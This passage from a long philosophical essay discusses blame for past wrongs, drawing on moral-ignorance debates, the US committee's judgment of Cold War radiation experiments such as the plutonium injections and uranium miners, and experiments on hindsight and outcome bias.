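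In *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, Arpaly supports Harman's conclusion with the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps the slave Jim escape although he believes that this is wrong. She argues that if honest moral ignorance cancelled blame, it should also cancel credit, just as someone who hands over vitamins believing they are poison gets no credit. But Huck does seem to deserve credit. Someone on Rosen's side could reply that blame needs stricter conditions than credit because it can do more damage, but they would have to give up the parallel between moral and factual ignorance in step 2.

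Arpaly also suggests why we go easy on earlier generations if ignorance is no excuse. Anger depends on what we are used to. We expect a man born in 1900 to have sexist opinions, so they do not make us angry, and we may mistake our lack of anger for a judgment that he is not to blame.

Harman may be right about slavery, where the victim's suffering is easy to see. Her position is harder to apply to a small, invisible risk spread over thousands of people, because even someone who cares about all of them may not realize that it is wrong to expose them without asking. For such risks, FitzPatrick's question about what we could reasonably have expected of people seems a better guide.

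### The year of birth as luck

Nobody chooses when to be born, so the moral ideas that people grow up with depend on circumstantial luck. Two directors might have the same character, each doing whatever their organisation expects and thinking no further. One runs a test in 1949 without warning anybody, while the other runs it sixty years later and warns everybody because the rules now require it. Under a strict Control Principle, we may not think worse of the earlier director, since the only difference between them is the year.

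The principle alone requires only that we treat the earlier and later directors equally, which we could also do by thinking less of the later one. But if the earlier director could not help his ignorance, the principle supports leniency toward the past. Leniency also supports the principle. If we excuse the earlier director because he could not control when he lived, it is hard to blame the unlucky director for the wind, which he could not control either.

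People who want outcomes to count and also want to be lenient toward the past therefore need a reason for leniency other than luck. Fricker's reason is that we cannot reasonably expect people to act on a thought they were in no position to have. The unlucky director, by contrast, was in a position to call off the test. Fricker accepts that luck still affects blame, as in the case of the schoolmaster who was beaten as a child, and she reads Rosen as trying to remove its influence almost entirely. Harman accepts an even larger role for luck. She says that some people are unlucky enough to live in circumstances that make them morally worse, and that they are still to blame.

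### Telling culpable ignorance from innocent ignorance

Most of these philosophers agree that some moral ignorance is blameworthy, so anyone judging a past test needs ways to recognise that kind of ignorance. Four questions help with this. A US government committee later faced similar questions about Cold War radiation experiments.

Rudy-Hiller thinks people almost never come to see an accepted practice as wrong by private reflection alone, and usually need dissenters to show them. If critics spoke up and the people in charge heard them, ignorance is a poor excuse. It is harder to say how many critics are enough, and Fricker doubts there is a clear answer. When a project is secret, a lack of objections is weak evidence that people found it acceptable. Hardly anyone outside the Green Run could have objected to it, so their silence does not count in its planners' favor.

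**Did they hide what they did?** FitzPatrick treats concealment as a sign that people knew they were doing wrong, or at least that others would think so. He also gives the counterexample of Eric Poehlman, a University of Vermont scientist who falsified data and hid it, but told a court that the falsification had come to seem right because the people in his laboratory depended on grants for their salaries. In weapons work, secrecy can also have an innocent explanation, since governments hide tests from their enemies. It is more suspicious when it outlasts the military need, as it may have with the Green Run, which stayed secret until 1986, though methods for detecting foreign bomb factories can remain sensitive for a long time.

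One way to tell whether people understood a moral rule is to check whether they applied it to some people and not to others. Arpaly describes "cover beliefs", which people cite to justify what they want to do anyway. For example, some people say they object to gay couples because such couples cannot conceive, but they don't object to infertile heterosexual couples. Similarly, an official who insists on warnings for his own staff but gives none to the neighbours clearly understands why warnings matter. The evidence from the 1954 Bravo nuclear test is mixed. The navy had moved the people of Rongelap in 1946, so it knew of this precaution. But Bravo's fallout also reached 28 American servicemen, which counts against the charge that the commanders protected only their own.

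**Did they benefit from not asking?** Moody-Adams raises this question. A benefit shows only a motive for not asking, and nearly everyone gains something from the customs of their time, so it means little without other evidence. The absence of a benefit may be more informative. Arpaly mentions the once almost universal belief that masturbation is gravely wrong, which led to cruelty to children. Most people who held this belief had nothing to gain from it and had never heard anyone doubt it, so their mistake was probably honest.

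### Being unsure is not the same as being ignorant

These excuses cover people who thought their act was permissible or never thought about it, but not people who suspected it might be wrong. In Harman's variation on the poisoning case, the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the powder is cyanide and puts it in the coffee anyway. She does not know that it is poison, but we can blame her without asking how she came to be unsure. Rosen grants this. Harman thinks the same holds for moral doubt, at least if the person has another option that is clearly permissible.

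Doubt of this kind is common in decisions about technological risk. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, lists several competing accounts of when people may expose others to a risk. Under one, the benefits must outweigh the harms; under another, the people exposed must have given fully informed consent; and under a third, the risk must belong to a fair system that works to their advantage. An official who knows every relevant probability may still be unsure which account is right.

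Some philosophers propose a calculation for such cases:

expected choiceworthiness = sum over all theories of (confidence in the theory × how good the option is according to it)

Van de Poel gives the example of a government deciding on a pandemic lockdown. The government has confidence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory that puts the most vulnerable first and 0.2 in libertarianism. A full lockdown scores 20, 50 and 0 points under these theories. Weighted by confidence, its total is (0.3 × 20) + (0.5 × 50) + (0.2 × 0) = 31, while a partial lockdown and no lockdown each total 26. But if the government instead chose the option whose worst score under any theory is highest, it would choose no lockdown.

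Van de Poel rejects the calculation, partly because nobody knows how to put rival theories on one scale and partly because officials cannot justify a decision to the people affected by citing a total. He argues that moral uncertainty creates new duties. Officials may have to reduce the uncertainty before they act, take extra precautions, look for other options, or choose a course that they can reverse. He also recommends adapting Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, in which decision-makers imagine each possible outcome and ask whether their choice would still seem acceptable. In van de Poel's version, they ask this from the standpoint of several moral theories and of values that people may hold in the future. Because they do this before anyone knows the result, they can consider later judgments without hindsight bias.

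He does think moral ignorance can sometimes excuse people, and asks what more we could demand of those who have honestly tried to resolve their doubts. But they must have tried. If Arthur Compton really set a limit of three in a million on the chance of destroying the world, he had seen that how much risk to accept was a moral question. He could not then plead ignorance of it, and would have to explain how he chose the number and whom he asked.

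## How a US government committee judged the Cold War radiation experiments

In 1993 a series of news articles identified five hospital patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s, and reports of other radiation research on unwitting people followed. On 15 January 1994 President Clinton asked fourteen private citizens, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, to judge what American officials and doctors had done up to fifty years earlier. The committee also examined secret releases of radioactive material, such as the Green Run. Its charter covered 1944 to 1974 and required it to consider both the ethical standards of the time and those that existed when it reported. The members had to decide for themselves which standards to judge by, which they called the problem of retrospective moral judgment.

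According to the committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, thirteen of the members were experts in fields such as bioethics, radiation oncology, history and law, and one represented the general public. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee. Between April 1994 and July 1995 the members held sixteen public meetings and heard more than 200 witnesses. Clinton ordered federal agencies to open their files, including secret ones. Mark Goodman, who worked on the releases, later explained that the staff did most of the historical research and drafted findings for the members to consider.

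The committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments that the government had sponsored. Most used tracers, small amounts of radioactive material that let researchers follow a substance through the body, probably in doses similar to those used today. For the great majority of experiments, the committee found only fragments of the records, which usually didn't give the subjects' names or doses. It therefore concentrated on case studies in eight categories, ranging from the plutonium injections to the health of uranium miners.

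### Three kinds of standards

The committee judged the past by basic ethical principles, by the policies of government agencies at the time, and by the professional rules that were widely accepted at the time. The American Academy of Health Physics' *Professional Ethics* (1996), which reprints part of the argument for specialists in radiation safety, gives the six basic principles:

- Do not treat people as mere means to the ends of others.
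- Do not deceive others.
- Do not inflict harm or the risk of harm.
- Promote welfare and prevent harm.
- Treat people fairly and with equal respect.
- Respect the self-determination of others.

The committee thought every morally serious person accepts these principles. Each has exceptions because the principles can conflict, and the committee did not try to rank them in the abstract. The principle about harm also covers risk, so a researcher can violate it without hurting anybody.

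The committee supported applying the principles to any period by observing that people commonly judge past figures by them. This is a weak argument, since a relativist would answer that people are commonly mistaken in doing so. But the principles are so general that few officials in 1945 would have rejected them. It is hard to imagine an official arguing that doctors may deceive their patients whenever it is convenient. Officials could more plausibly have disagreed about what the principles required in a particular hospital, and the committee took that into account when it considered blame.

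Agency policies bind people for a different reason. An agency that adopts a policy in effect promises to make reasonable efforts to follow it, and people who voluntarily take a job there take on its duties. For example, *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research*, a 1953 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense, accepted research on volunteers "under recognized safeguards" to develop defences against atomic and other weapons. An official who ignored a policy like this would need an excuse. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments would not blame an official for failing to carry out an immoral policy.

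Professional rules rest on a bargain in which society lets doctors largely regulate themselves and doctors accept limits on how they use their power and knowledge. The committee thought that if a profession fails to regulate itself, the profession as a whole can be to blame.

Nobody can call a verdict anachronistic if it rests on an agency's own policy or a profession's own rules at the time. But when an agency had no policy or a profession tolerated a bad practice, the committee could rely only on the basic principles, and critics were most likely to object to those verdicts.

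The framework fits medical experiments better than nuclear tests. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments acknowledged that a requirement of individual consent does not apply to intentional releases of radiation, and that risk, benefit and national security have different implications there. A doctor can ask a patient for permission, but the planners of a release could hardly have obtained consent from everyone downwind, although they could have warned them.

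### When a wrong act does not bring blame

Michael Yesley, a lawyer at the Los Alamos laboratory, reviewed the committee's reasoning in *“Ethical Harm” and the Plutonium Injection Experiments* (Los Alamos Science, 1995). He highlighted the committee's view that an act could have been wrong without anyone deserving blame for it. The committee also held that several facts could lessen blame.

The committee blamed people less if they acted from "culturally induced moral ignorance" that they could not reasonably have been expected to overcome. This is close to FitzPatrick's view and much less generous than Rosen's, since people are still to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have avoided. The committee also made allowances when people had worked out only later how to apply a principle in detail. A doctor in 1946 might have accepted that patients have a right to decide for themselves without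 having any idea of a modern consent form. People were also less to blame, in the committee's view, if they thought the research posed little or no risk, or had reason to believe that it might help the patient.

These last two factors concern what people believed beforehand, so they don't favor a doctor just because a patient unexpectedly recovered or a dangerous experiment happened to do no harm.

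### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, researchers working for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and its successor injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium. Nobody expected the patients to benefit. The researchers wanted to protect workers in weapons plants, and they measured how much of the injected plutonium the patients excreted so that they could estimate a worker's exposure from the worker's own excretion.

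The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments tried to establish what the doctors had told their patients. The evidence suggested that the patients at Rochester, New York, knew nothing. A physician at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who claimed to have injected a Mr. Cade, reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent. An investigator in Chicago recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily for the benefit of the patients", which wrongly suggested that it might benefit them. Two physicians in California attested that a patient, Elmer Allen, had agreed to an experimental procedure. The committee doubted that they had told Allen the procedure could not help him, because his own physician was later told that the follow-up studies concerned his treatment.

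The researchers did not expect immediate illness, but plutonium could cause cancer ten or twenty years later. They tried to limit this danger by choosing patients who were likely to die sooner. At Chicago, where they gave the highest doses, all three patients were apparently terminally ill. Elsewhere they chose less carefully. Some patients turned out to have been misdiagnosed, and a few of those at Rochester were still alive more than twenty years later. The committee could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed any individual.

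The committee found that the researchers had clearly violated the basic principles by using people as mere means and deceiving them without an acceptable justification. It also judged the wrongs by how much risk they involved, so injecting Mr. Cade, an apparently healthy man in his early fifties, was worse in this respect than injecting someone with weeks to live. But the dying patients had the same claim to respect, so their treatment was still unacceptable even though they faced no real risk of cancer.

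Yesley thinks that most of the patients, or others in their place, would probably have agreed if the doctors had asked them. The committee also saw no reason why the researchers could not have found volunteers, and noted that people had written to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to volunteer for such work. The likely availability of volunteers removes the best excuse for the offence, because the researchers could have obtained the same data honestly with little difficulty.

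Agency policy helps less in judging the injections. Yesley found no regulation from the time that required doctors to get hospital patients' consent. The AEC took over from the Manhattan Project in January 1947 and learned that the patients might not have consented. It responded by requiring informed consent and a prospect of benefit in future research, but it kept the past injections secret.

That response makes a later experiment harder to defend. From 1953 to 1957, Massachusetts General Hospital and Oak Ridge National Laboratory injected uranium into eleven dying patients without expecting to help them. The doses were at least comparable to one that had measurably harmed a patient at Rochester. One of the eleven was an accident victim whom the hospital never identified. He arrived unconscious and could not have been told about the experiment, although an investigator testified in 1995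 that it was his practice to tell patients everything the doctors knew.

The professional rules were the hardest to establish. Doctors in the 1940s commonly experimented on patients without telling them, and a 1946 letter described such injections as normal at the California hospital. In the transcript of the committee's meeting on 8 May 1995, the staff tried to summarise what doctors accepted in that period. Doctors thought they needed consent from healthy volunteers, but not from patients given an experimental treatment meant to help them. When an experiment could not help the patient, medical tradition offered little beyond a duty to do no harm.

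Jonathan Moreno, a member of the staff, argued that this was inconsistent, because doctors already had a rule about consent but did not apply it to sick people, who had at least as strong a claim to its protection. The argument is persuasive because it uses only a rule that the doctors accepted. A doctor might have replied that patients trusted him to decide for them. That would partly defend giving them an unproven treatment, but it is a poor defence of giving them plutonium, since they trusted him to act for their good.

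In its final report, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments agreed with Moreno on the main point. It concluded that even at that time, doctors had no moral authority to use patients without their knowledge in research that could not benefit them. One member did not accept the committee's reading of the evidence about the injections. The others allowed for a possible exception, a polonium experiment at Rochester whose five subjects had apparently volunteered.

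### National security

The existence of plutonium had been classified, and the committee accepted that the doctors might have had to withhold the names of secret substances. But a doctor could still have said that he wanted to inject a radioactive material for research and that it would not help the patient. National security did not require him to give patients the impression that the injection was treatment.

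The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found documents suggesting that the Atomic Energy Commission kept the injections secret from 1947 onwards because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity. When officials organised follow-up studies in 1973, they did not tell two surviving patients the purpose of the studies. They also misled Elmer Allen's physician and the families of dead patients by telling them that the studies concerned past medical treatment.

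The committee did not condemn all secret research. It recommended that classified experiments on people require informed consent, with no exemptions, and approval by an independent panel with security clearances. It wanted a similar panel to review secret releases into the environment. It was more cautious in judging past releases. Its members could assess what medical experiments had contributed to medicine, but they said they lacked the expertise to assess contributions to national defence. This left a gap in their judgment of the releases, because deciding whether a risk to thousands of people was justified requires knowing what the releases were for and how much they achieved.

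### Blame, harm and remedies

In its general finding, the committee held officials and researchers blameworthy for having no policies and practices to protect people in research that could not benefit them medically. It considered them less blameworthy where there was reason to think the research might help the subjects. Yesley calls this finding "somewhat opaque", and it does change the subject slightly. Particular doctors wronged particular patients, but the committee blamed a large and mostly unnamed group for an omission.

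The finding does not depend on injury. The committee thought that most tracer studies of adults were unlikely to have caused physical harm, and it reached a similar conclusion about the intentional releases for which dose reconstructions existed. But all fourteen members agreed that people whom researchers had used without their consent "were wronged even if they were not harmed". If two patients in the same ward had received the same injection and the same false explanation, the committee would have condemned both injections, even if one patient died of cancer and the other lived to ninety. In the terms of the two test directors, it judged the act ex ante.

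The committee gave outcomes more weight when it considered remedies. It recommended an apology and compensation for people physically injured by experiments that had no prospect of medical benefit. For people who were wronged but unharmed, most members favoured an apology without payment. They made an exception where the government had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or liability and so denied people the chance to pursue a claim. The families of the plutonium patients qualified for compensation on that ground and did not have to prove that the plutonium had made anyone ill.

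This division matches the distinction between blame and what is owed. It does not fully settle the argument about resultant luck, because the committee also thought it "surely worse, from an ethical standpoint" to have been both wronged and harmed. That is certainly worse for the patient, but it may not make the doctor more to blame, and the committee could recommend its remedies without deciding whether it does.

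Three members opposed even the apology for people who had suffered no physical injury. Some feared that apologising to one group would offend others whose experiences were similar but whose records were missing. Another objection was that researchers in other fields had treated many people just as badly without using radiation, and those people would get nothing. The majority replied that an apology is a matter of justice, and that the government should not withhold it from people who clearly deserve it just because other cases remain unclear. That seems the better argument, since a court does not refuse to compensate one victim because the evidence about another is missing.

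### The uranium miners

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found both a serious wrong and a great deal of harm in the case of the uranium miners. From the 1940s to the 1960s, men in the western United States mined uranium for nuclear weapons and were exposed to radon, a radioactive gas, in the mines. According to the committee, at least several hundred of them died of lung cancer as a result. The government was studying the miners' health while they worked. Their exposure was well above levels already known to be hazardous, yet the government neither required mine ventilation nor adequately warned the men.

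This verdict depends very little on hindsight. The planners of the Green Run at Hanford could not have allowed for iodine in milk, because nobody knew about it. But officials responsible for the mines knew about the danger and knew that ventilation would reduce it. They also didn't need a new moral idea to see what was wrong, since anyone who accepted that workers should not breathe poisonous air could see it.

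The government's conduct elsewhere makes the failure harder to excuse. At the May meeting, committee member Nancy Oleinick asked why the government had regulated exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal, but not the uranium mines. She also mentioned that the AEC would supply radioactive isotopes only to hospitals that set up local committees, which had to consider risk but not consent. So even if officials had not yet thought seriously about patients' consent, they could not claim that they had never thought about limiting exposure to radiation.

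If the miners had been luckier and fewer had developed cancer than expected from the radon levels, the officials would still have taken the same unjustified risk. However, the deaths do affect how much the government owes. The committee asked the administration and Congress to consider compensating all miners who developed lung cancer after some minimum time underground, such as a year, without requiring proof of a particular level of exposure.

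### The argument over individual blame

The committee's members disagreed throughout about whether the final report should include judgments of individual culpability and wrongdoing, according to *The Controversy over Retrospective Moral Judgment* (1996) by Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who wrote papers on retrospective judgment for the committee.

The transcript of the committee's *Public Meeting* (1995) on 19 January records the disagreement. Buchanan argued in his draft that failing to acknowledge violations of people's rights would itself disrespect them. Henry Royal, a physician on the committee, replied that the members could make either of two mistakes, failing to blame people who deserved it or blaming people who did not. He asked whether Buchanan was much more worried about the first. Buchanan denied it and said his task was to explain when judgments of culpability are coherent and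 justified.

Royal's argument was reasonable. A committee that lowers its standard of proof will blame more innocent people, just as medical tests that miss fewer diseases usually raise more false alarms. Most of the people this committee blamed would be dead or too old to answer. But clearing everyone for lack of certainty would also do harm, because it would give the patients' families reason to think that nobody took their complaint seriously.

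By May the members were arguing about whether the government should have had any rules on consent. Patricia King, a lawyer, would not say it should have without evidence either that the general standards of the time called for such a policy or that an agency had announced a principle and then ignored it. She had found neither for the agencies without a policy. Mary Ann Stevenson, a physician, accepted that precedents existed for protecting healthy subjects, but wondered whether the delay in protecting patients was an "unfortunate learning curve" in a new field.

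King's demand is a good safeguard against hindsight because it stops a committee from treating the winning side of an old debate as obvious from the beginning. But it would be too strict as the only test, because an agency that never discussed a danger could escape blame more easily than one that discussed it and set a rule. Dan Guttman, a staff member, raised a harder possibility, that some people at the centre of these programmes had known the right principle without establishing a policy, in which case they could hardly plead ignorance.

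The final finding went further than King was willing to go in May, at least for research that could not benefit its subjects. The committee held the Manhattan Project's administration, the AEC, their responsible officials and the doctors involved accountable for the wrongs of the injections. It referred to the people by role and did not say how much blame each deserved.

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp thought this was too little. In *Looking Back and Judging Our Predecessors* (1996), he agreed that people and institutions can sometimes be held responsible after half a century, but objected that the committee did not follow its own framework. It had carefully distinguished wrongness from blame and listed facts that reduce blame, yet it concentrated on wrongdoing and never thoroughly assessed culpability or excuses. He was harsher on a separate inquiry by the University of California at San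 Francisco, which reached no significant judgment of either wrongdoing or culpability.

Buchanan also wanted more attention to individuals. In *Judging the Past* (1996) he argued that people should not escape blame by hiding behind institutions. Someone who expects to be judged personally, even late, has a reason to behave better now. The argument has some force, although a verdict that may arrive fifty years later is a weak deterrent. It also applies only if the committee can find out who did what, because blaming the wrong people would teach officials that their conduct does not affect how others judge them.

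### How much the records could support

The best defence of the committee is that it had too little evidence. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments described the historical record as murky. It had almost no information about consent in most experiments, and it had neither the time nor the money to investigate countless individual cases. To decide how much a doctor was to blame, the members would have needed to know what he believed about the risk, what he told the patient and whether anyone had objected, and they could not learn any of this from a surviving dose record.

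This defence succeeds for most of the nearly 4,000 experiments. Condemning a practice takes less evidence than condemning a person, and the committee was right not to guess. The defence is less convincing for the plutonium injections, where the committee's members found it remarkable how much evidence had survived. The AEC had interviewed the principal researchers in 1974 and kept records of the interviews. The committee knew which hospitals had taken part, roughly what several patients had been told, and some of the physicians involved. It could have examined the excuses of particular doctors one by one and stated where the evidence was insufficient.

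The defence also helps the government more than it should. The committee found that agencies had often failed to create or keep adequate records of secret programmes. A doctor should still get the benefit of the doubt when someone else lost the records, but an agency that had a duty to keep them has a much weaker claim to it.

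## How knowing the outcome changes people's judgments: the experiments

Almost everyone who judges an old experiment or weapons test knows how it turned out, as the members of the Advisory Committee did. Psychologists study the effect of this knowledge by giving people the same story with different endings, or with no ending, and comparing their judgments. In most of these experiments, each person sees only one version.

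Baruch Fischhoff published the first experimental evidence of hindsight bias in 1975. He called it "creeping determinism" because events seem inevitable once they have happened. The effect is reliable but usually modest. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability*, cite two reviews that pooled many experiments, with average effects of 0.35 and 0.39 on a measure called Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

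### One operation, two endings

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment on outcome bias, twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated fifteen medical decisions, which differed in who made the decision and whether it turned out well. The students gave better ratings to the decisions that turned out well, even though they said outcomes should not affect their judgment. Since each student saw several versions of a case, some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

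In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated one of these cases with 692 people recruited online, after registering their predictions and analysis. Each participant read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In different versions of the story, either the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about the story correctly, including one about the 8%, before they could continue.

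On these figures the operation was a good bet. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive surgery, it gave him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years instead of 10, with less pain. Participants rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a difference of 1.10. People who read about a failure still tended to approve, but much less strongly. When the patient had decided, the difference was 0.77. The original differences for this case were 0.53 and 0.21, but the comparison is rough because the design changed.

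Only 44 participants said that the outcome definitely or probably should not count. They showed the bias too, averaging 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, but the group is too small to show how strong their bias was. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, so they were not making a mistake by their own standards.

The replication confirms that the effect is real, though it used only one story. Aiyer and colleagues never asked participants how likely a failure had been, so the replication does not show that people had the right probability in mind and still rated the decision lower. Someone who remembered the 8% might have concluded, after reading that the operation failed, that this patient had been at higher risk than most.

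### The same flood evidence, before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, did ask about probability. They showed 76 Stanford students a half-hour slide show with recorded voices about a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth. The river normally froze in winter and boats stopped running, so the city needed a bridge operator in those months only to watch for floods. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage. Hiring the operator therefore made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above

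100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10%

Twenty-five students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other 51 heard the same witnesses as jurors in a trial. In the trial, the city had not hired anyone, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the jurors to estimate the probability of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision. Only 24% of the committee members wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city responsible for not doing so. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the probability.

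About half of the jurors also received a warning. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, and the city's lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come. Of these jurors, 56% held the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. The results show no sign that the warning helped, though with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

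The witnesses gave the committee members some reason for their answer. The river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. But nobody knew how often the bridge would trap ice or a loose boat. The case therefore has no true probability to compare with the answers, so the experiment shows that the two groups disagreed but not which was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, in which case some of the error would be the committee members'.

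They also admit that a trial, unlike a planning hearing, is partly about finding someone to blame, that the students answered alone instead of deliberating like a jury, and that the estimates clustered around the 10% threshold. Students who decided against the city put the chance of a flood at about 16% in the hearing and 18% in the trial, while those who sided with the city averaged about 7% in both. Some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to fit it.

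### Professionals do it too

Experience does not seem to remove these effects. Strohmaier and colleagues tested 1,729 people who work on insolvency and business rescue, most of whom investigate or decide whether company directors are liable. They were mainly lawyers, accountants and insolvency practitioners, with only a few judges. Each read about a new chief executive who proposes a risky plan to save a troubled company. The researchers excluded people who read the case implausibly fast, which left 1,469.

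In the first study, half of the participants also learned that the company went bankrupt. They estimated that the chance of bankruptcy had been 52% beforehand, compared with 48% among those who did not know the outcome. They rated the plan as clearly worse (6.2 versus 4.8 on an 11-point scale where higher means worse) and held the executive slightly more legally responsible. The four-point difference in perceived probability seems too small to explain how much worse they rated the plan, so something else probably affected their judgments too.

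In a second study, some participants learned that the plan had saved the company. On a seven-point scale, where higher again meant worse, participants rated the plan 4.5 after a bankruptcy, 3.6 with no ending and 2.5 after a rescue. Success therefore improved ratings of the plan at least as much as failure worsened them. An official who reviews a dangerous test that went well may likewise think better of the planning than it deserves.

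This time, professionals who knew about the bankruptcy did not hold the executive more legally responsible than those who had not been told the outcome. However, the group that had not been told had to read a description of the bankruptcy and say how responsible he would be if it happened. Both groups had therefore pictured the bankruptcy before they answered, so this is a weak test of whether knowing the outcome changes people's judgments.

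Strohmaier and colleagues suspect that some people first want to blame someone and then come to see the disaster as foreseeable because that justifies the blame. They asked participants how strongly they believed in free will, as a measure of readiness to punish. Strong believers showed larger distortions on several questions after a bankruptcy, but not after a rescue. This result fits their suspicion, but belief in free will is a very indirect measure of wanting to blame someone.

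### Seeing both endings

If each person in an experiment sees only one ending, we cannot tell whether people think the ending ought to matter. Those who blame the unlucky person more may believe in moral luck, or they may not notice that the ending is affecting their judgment. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery distinguished between these possibilities by showing some people both endings.

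Their first story is close to Nagel's example of the parent and the bath. Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old son standing beside a bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, while Beth's is still standing where she left him. When 196 people each read about only one of the mothers, those who read about Anna blamed her more than the others blamed Beth (an effect of 0.39) and thought she deserved much more punishment (0.79). Another 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers, and 87% of them blamed the two equally, while 64% gave them the same punishment.

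In the second story, a toymaker does not test the paint from a new supplier that has had trouble with lead. Three children die in one version and none in the other. Among 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally and 55% punished them equally.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the extra blame for an unlucky person is usually a mistake, which people correct when they can compare the lucky and unlucky cases. They liken it to misreading a correct sentence such as "The old man the boat", which readers accept once they see how it works. If they are right, the philosophers' puzzle mostly disappears, because it depends on people still blaming the unlucky person more after comparing the cases.

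The comparison may steer people towards equal ratings, because anyone who reads the two stories in a row can see that only the ending differs and may give matching answers to look consistent. The participants were also Americans recruited online, who always read the unlucky case first. The wording may matter too, because the researchers asked how "blameworthy" the mothers were, and they mention unpublished work suggesting that questions about "blame" are more sensitive to outcomes.

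None of this seems enough to overturn the result for blame, since the majorities are large and other studies have found similar ones. The objection also doesn't explain why so many people gave Anna and Beth the same blame but different punishments. But a minority did blame Anna more, so her average blame was still slightly higher than Beth's when people rated both.

### From harm to blame

Most people do not seem to think that outcomes should affect blame, but outcomes do affect it when people see only one ending. An experiment by Kneer and Machery may help explain why. They asked each of 566 people about one of the two mothers. Those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59%, and those who read that the boy was fine put it at 47%. The first group agreed more strongly that the mother should have expected an accident, but they did not think that she had actually known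 more.

Kneer and Skoczeń studied this chain in ten experiments with 2,043 people, using five designs with two stories each. In one story, Ms Russel houses her strawberry pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides it will not flood this year and spends the flood protection money on new kitchens for the pickers. Either the river stays low or a sudden flood kills a worker and his two children. In the other story, a man tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a deserted highway, and either meets nobody or hits another driver.

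People who read about a harm thought it had been more likely, rated the person as more negligent and blamed them more. Once the researchers controlled for people's ratings of probability and negligence, the outcome had no detectable further effect on blame. They interpreted this to mean that harm makes the risk look bigger, which makes the person look more careless and so leads people to blame them more. The only mistake in this sequence is seeing a bigger risk because harm occurred.

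The statistics alone cannot establish the chain, because the same pattern could appear if people blamed first and then adjusted their probability estimates to match, as Strohmaier and colleagues suspect. Also, the probability answer that mattered for blame in the flood story came from a question about whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood. That is close to asking whether she was careless, so a link between the answers and blame is to be expected.

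### Three attempts to remove the bias

The tests of remedies give better evidence because Kneer and Skoczeń tried to change how likely people thought the outcome was, then checked whether blame changed too.

Their first remedy was to ask people to estimate the probability before telling them the outcome. This had little effect. When the results from both stories were pooled, it did not reliably reduce the outcome's effect on judgments of negligence or blame. People apparently did not feel bound by their earlier estimates.

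Next they described both possible endings to people and told them which one had happened. This worked much better. They could no longer detect differences in perceived probability or negligence. The effect on blame fell by about half in the flood story and disappeared in the driving story.

The third remedy was an expert witness. In the flood story, for example, the expert told the court that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%. Differences in perceived probability and negligence again became too small to detect, and the effect on blame shrank but did not disappear.

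The table shows the size of the remaining effect as Cohen's d. The first row is for people who saw one ending and had no help.

| | Blame, flood | Punishment, flood | Blame, driving | Punishment, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending, no remedy | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Estimating the probability beforehand | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Considering the other ending | 0.48 | 0.44 | none detected | 0.91 |
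| Expert states the probability | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

Considering the other ending helped here, but the judge's similar advice had no effect on the Duluth jurors. This is probably because Kneer and Skoczeń gave participants the other ending in writing, whereas the judge only encouraged jurors to think of one. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier experiments had reduced hindsight bias by making people write down reasons why things might have turned out differently. Telling people about the bias had failed before, and so had offering them rewards for unbiased answers.

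This remedy takes so little effort that any committee could use it. Members reviewing the Green Run could write a page on how the same night would look if several local children had developed thyroid cancer, then check whether their opinion of the planners had changed. For Castle Bravo, they would describe the fallout drifting over empty sea.

Expert estimates of probability are harder to use outside an experiment. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that a single figure from an expert has so much influence that courts should choose their experts carefully. An expert who now estimates how risky an old nuclear test was also knows how it turned out. An estimate written before the test would be much better evidence, provided that the people who wrote it were not the ones who wanted the test to go ahead.

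### Punishment

In the table, the outcome still affects punishment under every remedy. Perceived probability and negligence explained only about a third of this effect in the flood story and about a quarter in the driving story. The rest seemed to come directly from the harm.

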